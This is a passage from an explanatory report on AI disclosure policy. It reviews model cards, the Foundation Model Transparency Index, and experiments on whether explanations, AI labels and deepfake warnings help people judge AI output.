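Some critics reject mandated disclosure almost entirely. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), he and Carl Schneider argue that it fails at several points. Politicians find disclosure easy to agree on, companies have little incentive to do it well, and most people cannot use what they receive, such as hospital consent forms and the small print on loans. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), the two say policymakers should decide which problems need regulation, then look for a response that would help.

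Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies and business ethics, replies in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that they overreach. He cites fuel-economy labels, energy labels and greenhouse-gas reporting as apparent successes, and argues that having to report can make a company examine its own conduct. He also points out that one of their examples, the enormous iTunes terms and conditions, is mostly text that Apple's lawyers wrote to protect the company. Some of his counterexamples, such as passports and tax returns, are weak. They give information to the government, which can act on it directly, so they show little about whether consumers can use a disclosure.

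The critics are most convincing about long documents meant for busy individuals. Their argument applies less to the mine case, because the audience there included professional investors who read company filings. But that case also supports one of their points, since the same safety records had been online for a decade before Congress moved them somewhere investors would look.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

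Weil and colleagues say that mandatory disclosure may be unsuitable when there is no agreed measure, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. The table compares the conditions that helped disclosure in other industries with those in AI.

| Condition | Where it held | How far it holds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A simple measure | Letter grades for restaurants | Possible for a hiring tool, which can report selection rates; hard for a general-purpose model with many uses |
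| A comparable unit | One county inspection system for most restaurants | Weak, because developers can choose different tests and there is often no agreed danger level |
| Figures from an independent source | Government inspectors in mines | Often missing, because developers run many of the tests themselves |
| An audience able to act | Investors who can sell, diners who can eat elsewhere | Better for employers buying software than for applicants, who cannot choose the tool that ranks them |
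| Information that stays current | Hygiene grades from regular inspections | Difficult, because an update can change a model soon after its developer publishes the results |

By this comparison, disclosure suits narrow tools better than general-purpose models. A regulator could require every vendor of hiring software to calculate selection rates the same way and show them to employers before a sale. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, warned in a 2005 Stanford GSB article that a standard rating works less well when customers want different things. A single safety grade for a chatbot would have that problem, because a school and a cybersecurity company worry about different failures. Intermediaries can make complex information easier to compare. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scores developers on how much they disclose, although a company can disclose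 a great deal about a dangerous model.

AI vendors could also avoid difficult cases, as the surgeons did. A vendor that has to publish its rate of wrongful rejections can improve the figure by refusing to score applicants with unusual careers. Those applicants gain nothing if employers ignore anyone without a score. A regulator could guard against this by requiring vendors to report what happened to everyone who applied, including those without a score, much as Dranove and colleagues followed all heart attack patients.

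Good disclosure rules may also take a long time to develop. Mary Graham's *Disclosure Dilemmas* notes that the US financial reporting laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first require standardised reports or cover banks and railways. The system improved over decades as investors, accountants and auditors came to depend on it and crises exposed its gaps. Graham recommends that AI rules include constant monitoring, frequent updates and enforcement from the start. Frontier AI developers may release several generations of models in the time it takes to improve one set of reporting rules.

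Even perfect disclosure would not prevent some harms, because the people who can act on it are not always the ones at risk. The victims of an attack planned with an AI model may not be its customers, so they cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer one. Weil and colleagues suggest that a ban may be better than disclosure when people would respond to the information so differently that an unacceptable hazard would remain, and they give mercury in food as an example. The same reasoning supports direct limits on a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a published warning would not stop an attacker and might attract one.

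## How much do AI developers disclose, and has it changed anything?

Much of what AI developers disclose is in documents that accompany a dataset or a model. The idea came from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed an equivalent for training data in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards the following year. System cards came later, as companies began to sell chatbots whose behaviour depends on filters and usage rules as well as on the model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023.

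| Document | What it covers | Typical contents | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Why someone made it, how they collected and cleaned it, suitable uses, who maintains it | Engineers choosing training data |
| Model card | A trained model | Training, test results, intended uses, limitations | Engineers and companies choosing a model |
| System card | A model and the safeguards around it | Risk tests, safeguards, enforcement of usage rules | Researchers, business customers, journalists, regulators |

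Such documents could reduce harm by helping readers avoid unsuitable data or models. Answering the questions may also draw the writers' attention to a problem. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists both among the aims of datasheets.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked whether measures like these help engineers find and deal with ethical problems. In a related 2021 study by Boyd, 23 engineers thought aloud while using a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. This fits the earlier evidence that structured questions help with problems people overlook. But the study was small, and engineers talking to a researcher may voice concerns they would keep to themselves at work.

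### What model cards leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
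| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model but not where it might fail. Hugging Face's user research had found that the sections on limitations and suitable uses were the hardest to write. Even a completed section could be of little help, because many test results were averages over a whole dataset, which can hide poor performance for one group. For example, a hiring model could be 95% accurate overall and still misjudge most applicants over 60.

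Software generated about 85% of the environmental impact sections from a standard template. Automation can therefore increase disclosure of things a computer can record, such as emissions from training. It helps less with disclosing limitations, because someone has to think about how people might misuse the model.

A later study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), checked 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% covered evaluation metrics, and roughly 60% named uses for which the model was unsuitable. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, or how well people can understand the model's workings. These figures do not show that cards have improved since 2022, because the sample was much smaller and the researchers assessed the contents differently.

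### A trial of better model cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a model card changes how often a model is downloaded. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models.

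The results differed between two batches of cards, uploaded a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as in their comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. But Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads, so the holiday does not explain the difference well. With so few models, chance is a plausible explanation.

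Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that better model cards reduce harm. Suppose people download a model 1,000 times a week, and 50 of those downloads (5%) are used for something the model cannot do safely. If a better card raises downloads by 29%, to 1,290, the unsafe share must fall below 3.9% for the number of unsafe uses to drop. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies that also look at how people use the models. A useful one would add warnings to randomly chosen cards, then check whether fewer people used those models for the purposes described in the warnings.

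### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A model card covers one model, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers everything a company publishes about its main model and how it runs its AI business. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that people build other products on. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities launched the index with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to measure how much developers shared and encourage them to share more.

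The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. They fall into three groups:

- **Upstream** indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, human labour and computing power. One asks how the developer pays the people who produce its training data.
- **Model** indicators cover the model's properties, abilities, risks and safeguards. One asks whether the developer tested for risks before release and published the results.
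- **Downstream** indicators cover distribution and use. One asks how the developer enforces its usage rules.

Two researchers score each indicator independently and settle any disagreements. In the latest edition they initially agreed 89% of the time. Companies can contest their scores before publication.

| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
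| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public sources | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored together) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies' own reports for seven, researchers' search for six | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

The 2025 edition is still the latest. All the indicators count equally, so a company gains as much by publishing its water use as by publishing its risk tests. Two companies with the same score may therefore disclose very different amounts about safety.

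### Why the average fell in 2025

Much of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 came from changes in which companies the index covered. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell from about 55 to 49, or 6 points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 with an average of about 22, and the index no longer included the group that scored 85 in 2024.

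*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also changed the questions. It used 100 indicators, of which 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine stayed the same. Some became harder to satisfy. In 2024 a developer could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

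Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. A company can reveal new information in its own report, but without one, researchers can use only what they find. The seven companies that wrote reports scored 54 on average, and the six that did not scored 25.

Part of that gap is probably real. The companies that wrote reports still did better on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a list of changes to the model. They averaged 4.6 points on these, against 3.5 for the other companies. But researchers also miss some information when they search. For the six companies without reports, Wan and colleagues used an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found more information than the researchers did on 13 indicators per company, and less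 on eight. The 2023 edition relied on human searching alone, so its scores may be somewhat too low.

Seven of the nine companies scored in both editions lost points. Mistral fell from 55 to 18 and Meta from 60 to 31, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. The gap between companies widened, which the average does not show.

### What companies stopped publishing

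The clearest evidence of a decline comes from facts that a company published in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues give several examples.

| Company | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments), plus computing, energy use and emissions from training | None of these |
| OpenAI | Its computing provider, Microsoft Azure | No provider named |
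| Meta | Type and number of chips used in training (16,000 Nvidia A100s) | Type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number |
| Amazon | How it handles new versions of its models | Only the life-cycle stage of each model |

By 2025, the companies had newer main models and no longer provided the same facts about them as they had about the older ones. The facts about the older models remained on the public record.

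Most of these examples matter more to researchers and competitors than to people an AI system might hurt, but some other omissions bear more directly on safety. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how it used reviewers and automated systems to detect misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned users. Its system card for o3, the model scored in 2025, had much less on enforcement. Meta listed the kinds of dangerous request that Llama 2 should refuse but published no similar list for Llama 4. Without such information, outsiders find it harder to tell whether a company has a safeguard.

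### What companies published because of the index

The index has clearly affected disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each in 2024. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, its main model at the time. The company Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. New information added about 14 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44.

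Companies released this information through the index, so it is reasonable to credit the index with much of it. Customers also had some influence, since some developers said they took part because customers had asked about transparency. The researchers were judging their own project's effect, but there is some outside support from a study of a different ranking, which covered privacy and free expression at technology companies. Its author interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups and concluded that the ranking had influenced companies.

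The 2025 edition again produced some new disclosures, especially about security. In 2023, US developers had promised the White House to protect their models from theft. An earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time. Still, the fall in participation suggests that publicity does not guarantee that companies will keep cooperating. A company that expects a poor score can decline to submit a report, although the researchers may score it anyway.

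### From disclosure to less harm

These are effects on disclosure, the first step in the action cycle. Bommasani and colleagues and Wan and colleagues did not measure whether readers used the new information, whether companies changed their models because of it, or whether fewer people came to harm. A high score on the index does not show that a model is safe, because the index awards a point for publishing risk results, however good or bad they are. IBM published results for seven kinds of risk, ranging from 0.81 to 0.87 on a scale where higher is better, and would have earned the same point with much worse results.

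Publishing results can lead companies to fix their systems, but the best-known example began with tests by outsiders. In 2018, researchers tested face-recognition systems from three companies, which had not disclosed their error rates for different groups of people, and published those rates. A year later, all three companies had considerably reduced the gaps between groups.

Outsiders can seldom check developers' own figures. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

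Developers disclose even less about risks and safeguards. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but none enabled outsiders to repeat those tests. Stanford HAI likewise found that almost all leading developers report results on standard tests of ability, but few report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. Developers have a reason to report ability more readily than risk, since good scores help them sell models and disclosing risks may help someone sue them.

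No company published detailed figures for how much people use its main model, so outsiders cannot calculate incidents per use. Publishing monthly usage by country and type of task would help researchers measure harm far more than another description of a model's abilities. Anthropic has come closest by publishing an analysis of the subjects of one million conversations, but this does not give total use.

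### The costs developers cite

Companies increasingly give reasons for withholding information. In 2025, Anthropic gave the same reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. Google's reasons were more specific. It said that figures on computing power, combined with details of a model's size and design, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers copy the model.

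IBM and Writer both disclose their computing, energy use and costs, but they are weak evidence that the largest developers could do the same. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues note that the developers thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it, and these companies may have more to lose from disclosure. Meta and DeepSeek are better comparisons. Meta published the total chip hours it used to train Llama 4, and DeepSeek disclosed its hardware and how long training took. Both had released their models for anyone to download, so they had fewer design secrets to protect. Their example shows that a major developer can publish such figures and stay in business, but not that publishing them has no commercial downside.

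Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic is more informative because they sell similar products and neither lets the public download its main model. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI missed, and OpenAI earned two that Anthropic missed. A close competitor of OpenAI apparently found the downsides of disclosure acceptable, at least on those 13 indicators.

Security is a good reason to withhold some details, but not a general description. If attackers know which websites a developer uses for training data, they can plant harmful material there. A developer that published every prompt from its biological-weapons tests might give ideas to the people it wants to stop. Anthropic and Google both cite security for some of their omissions, yet both describe how they protect their models from theft. A developer could similarly state what risks it tested for, who ran the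 tests and what they concluded, while giving the dangerous details only to a government agency.

Developers' legal risk comes mostly from training data, which may contain copyrighted books, private information or illegal images. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Average scores for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% in 2023 to 7% in 2024. Among the companies in the 2025 index, only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models that anyone can download, and none disclosed its training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Full disclosure is possible, since Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model, data and training code.

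A company has less to fear from publishing its data sources if it had a right to use all the data. Legal risk therefore explains why companies don't disclose their sources, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept this, because authors and patients can't defend their rights without knowing that a company used their work or records. The law does sometimes prevent disclosure. The German developer Aleph Alpha said it could not give outsiders access to its training data because copyright law required it to delete the data after use.

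Gathering the information also takes effort. Bommasani and colleagues found that lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives might all have to approve a disclosure, which is slow in a large company. Other companies hold some of the information, such as a cloud provider that knows how much electricity a training run used. In the 2025 index, a company still gets the point if it names whoever holds the missing information. The work of coordination may explain a late or incomplete report, but that explanation is harder to accept from a large company when much smaller ones disclose more.

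How much a developer discloses also seems to depend on who its customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 in 2025, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask questions before buying. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they give customers more information than they publish. The index counts only public information, so a developer with a low score may still disclose useful information to buyers. But a rejected job applicant, or a researcher checking whether a hiring tool is fair, cannot see what the vendor told the employer in private.

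## Do explanations, labels and notices protect the people who use AI?

Few people read a model card before deciding whether to believe a chatbot or accept a hiring tool's recommendation. They are more likely to notice a message that appears with the output. The table lists three kinds of message and the protection each should provide.

| Message | Example | How it should protect people |
|---|---|---|
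| Explanation of an output | "Not recommended: too little experience in sales" | Readers notice faulty reasoning and overrule the AI |
| Label saying that AI produced something | "AI-generated" under a picture | Viewers become more sceptical, so false or manipulative content has less effect |
| Warning of limits | "This chatbot can make mistakes" | Users check important answers |

Researchers can test these effects by deciding at random who sees a message.

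### How an explanation can persuade without helping

In a typical experiment on explanations, people make a series of decisions, such as whether a review is favourable, and the researchers know the right answers. Some people decide alone, some see an AI's recommendation, and some see the recommendation with an explanation. The AI is sometimes wrong, so the researchers can count how often people follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance. A useful explanation would reduce over-reliance without leading people to reject good advice.

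Suppose a recruiter decides whether to interview each of 100 applicants, and a hiring tool gives the right recommendation for 70 of them. The table shows a hypothetical result.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 30) | 15 | 22 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled (of 30) | 15 | 8 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 71 | 71 |

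The explanations lead the recruiter to follow seven more right recommendations and seven more wrong ones, so her accuracy stays at 71%. She may trust the tool more and feel more confident in her decisions, but she catches 8 of its 30 mistakes instead of 15.

### Experiments with earlier AI

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their score, and they would have done better still by leaving the task to the AI.

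Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level were right 89% of the time. With an explanation added, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different.

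On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, though, explanations seemed to help people when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to be wary of it.

Another approach is to use a model simple enough for people to understand. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some could see how the model calculated them. Those who saw a simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. People who could see the calculation were worse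 at correcting the model when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The extra detail seems to have distracted them, because the difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out the unusual layout on screen.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

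### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Overall accuracy in the table is the average of participants' accuracy when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong.

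| What people saw | Agreed when the chatbot was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. The effect was larger for right answers, so overall accuracy rose slightly. But average accuracy is a poor measure of safety if accepting a wrong answer about a medicine does more harm than doubting a right one.

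Sources worked better, although 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's sources. People also noticed some obvious flaws, agreeing with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. With no explanation, people accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. An explanation arguing for the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. This design is promising, but each group had only 25 people, so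 the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers, compared with no explanation, could easily be due to chance.

Palod and colleagues also found that people who saw a model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before answering, accepted 75% of right answers, but they accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation. They conclude that the trace persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, but these figures support that only for correct answers.

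The 2026 study *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had a more favourable result. People answering LSAT questions were right 48.5% of the time with only the AI's prediction and 72.5% with an explanation written by a language model. The AI alone scored 60%, so those given explanations must have corrected some of its mistakes.

One possible reason is that readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Even then, people have to want to check, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's conclusion tended to trust it even when its reasoning was flawed.

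In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their earlier work with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone. In experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. But experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways, and people can gain by following a good AI more often without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

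### When a person has the final say

Over-reliance on AI matters legally because many rules depend on a person to catch its errors. EU data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in those decisions. In another study it cites, even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

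Some overseers do the opposite and often overrule the AI. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while other studies found that judges frequently overruled such tools. Some judges made better decisions than the tool, but racial bias may explain some of the cases where judges departed from its advice. How often a person overrules the AI therefore cannot show whether oversight works. An employer would also need to check whether the recruiter's changes were right, for example by having a second person review a random sample without seeing the tool's score.

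*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several conditions for real oversight. The overseer must know they may overrule the system, and must see its confidence and limits when they decide. Their training should include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. They must also be able to overrule it without harming their career, which is difficult if their manager judges them by the number of cases they finish. These principles are sensible, but there is little evidence for them from ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks.

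### Warnings, friction and training

Warnings about an AI's limits are easy to add, and some evidence supports them. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could be effective. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also reduced over-reliance, but these methods often slowed users down and did not reliably help them follow good advice while rejecting bad advice. Showing the AI's predicted probabilities may not help much. In the 2026 LSAT experiment, people who saw them were right 47% of the time, about the same as those who saw only the AI's prediction.

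A stronger measure is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, measures like this reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do. In the apartment experiments, people who first made their own estimate seemed better at correcting the model's large mistakes. But three versions of the approach failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

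Friction also has drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the designs that reduced over-reliance most to be the most frustrating. These designs can also backfire in some settings, and *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions doctors who become so used to alerts that they stop paying attention. If deciding first adds one minute per applicant, 5,000 applications take about 83 more hours. An employer might therefore require it only for close decisions or for a random sample.

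Training people with known mistakes is worth testing because it can also measure how well they catch the AI's errors. An employer could plant 20 wrong recommendations in a recruiter's training cases, count how many she catches, and repeat the test a few months later. Employers could also divide the work so that the AI does only the parts it does better than the person. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, but did not establish that it caused them.

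### Knowing that advice comes from an AI

A label might protect people if they trust AI less than a human source. Leib, Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) by asking 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. People earned more for reporting higher numbers, up to £3 for a six. Nobody could detect an individual lie, but honest reports should average about 3.5, so a much higher group average indicates lying.

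Some participants first read advice, written by either a person or a language model, that encouraged them to lie or to be honest. Advice to lie increased dishonesty, while advice to be honest had no effect. Human and AI advice had about the same effect, and telling people that an AI had written the advice did not change their behaviour.

In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), an earlier experiment with an older model, the average report was 4.22 without advice and 4.99 after AI advice to lie. In *Testing Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Köbis, Leib and colleagues suggest that people who stand to gain from lying welcome encouragement, even from an AI, so a label gives them no reason to resist it.

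*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which labels also had little effect on political persuasion. In it, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, and the results rule out an effect of more than about two points either way.

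Gallegos and colleagues had corrected factual errors in the messages, so readers may have been right to judge the arguments on their merits. The experiment does not show how people would respond to a label on a false or manipulative message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such experiments, describes mixed results. In some, people found arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them.

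### Labels on pictures and videos

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a way that computers can detect, with a four-month grace period for existing systems. People who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic but false pictures, video or sound) must visibly disclose that they used AI, unless they are acting privately.

Viewers may treat such a label as evidence of whether a claim is true, though it only indicates that the picture was made with AI. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge news posts with pictures. When a false claim came with an AI-made picture, people correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the picture had a label and 82.1% if it did not. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe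 true claims with AI-made pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

This happened because people took a label describing how a picture was made as a sign of whether the claim was true. A charity might illustrate an accurate report about a flood with an AI-made picture, while a liar might use a real photograph of a different flood. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise tested labels on text in a representative sample of British adults. People thought labelled content was less accurate, but the wider effects were limited.

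A missing label can also mislead people. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which warnings on some items made the others seem more credible, even after researchers explained how they chose which items to label. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on high-risk subjects. If a missing label raised belief in a deepfake by half as much as a label lowered it, labelling at this rate would not reduce belief in deepfakes overall.

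Labels that warn of possible deception may work better than labels about origin. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but warnings about deception did more to discourage people from sharing them. However, someone must first decide whether a post is misleading, which takes longer than reading an origin mark in a file.

Even a direct warning does not entirely remove a deepfake's influence. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a fake video of an official admitting to a bribe. In one experiment, participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with a warning that the video was fake, and −0.29 among people who saw a version with the confession obscured. The warning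 removed about 60% of the video's effect. Most participants still relied on the video's content, including people who believed the warning. However, the scenario was fictional, and some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story.

General warnings may also make people doubt genuine material. When Clark and Lewandowsky reminded people that deepfakes exist, the average guilt rating after a real video fell from 2.18 to 1.49. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people knew that at least one of five videos was fake. Only 21.6% picked out just the fake, and nearly half suspected more than one video.

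### The penalty for admitting AI use

People who use AI in their work may also have to disclose it, which can make others trust them less. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a company fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% when the designers disclosed it. Trust fell even among people who often used AI themselves.

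Trusting people less for using AI may be reasonable if the AI does worse work, but it still gives them a reason to hide their use of it. The researchers found that trust fell even more when someone else exposed the use of AI. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and 30% by being exposed. If the designer cares only about trust, staying silent loses less of it on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds (20 ÷ 30).

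A legal duty to disclose does not remove this incentive by itself. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and that changing the wording did not prevent the drop. If nobody enforces the duty, people who disclose their AI use lose trust, while those who hide it do not. Creators on social media may face a similar choice. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with labelled content.

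### What a right to an explanation can still do

An explanation can help a job applicant even if it does not help the recruiter make better decisions. EU data-protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Suppose a rejected applicant learns that a tool scored her low for having too little sales experience. She can reply that the tool missed three years of sales work because her job had an unusual title. To contest the result, she needs a notice that software was used in the decision, an accurate explanation, and someone with the power to change the result.

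Explanations can also draw attention to unfairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested such explanations on people without legal expertise who made parole decisions with an AI's advice. The explanations led to fairer decisions. An experiment that measured only accuracy could miss this benefit.

A convincing explanation may not give the real reason for a decision. As Kim and colleagues point out, a chatbot's explanation usually argues that its answer is correct and may not describe how the model reached it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a different model wrote explanations arguing for the AI's answer after the AI had given it. People said these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for reasoning traces.

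An applicant who receives an explanation like that could waste her appeal on the wrong point. The employer can check the explanation by adding the missing three years of sales experience to her file and running the tool again. If her score hardly changes, the lack of experience was probably not the main reason for it.

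## Do independent audits get problems fixed?

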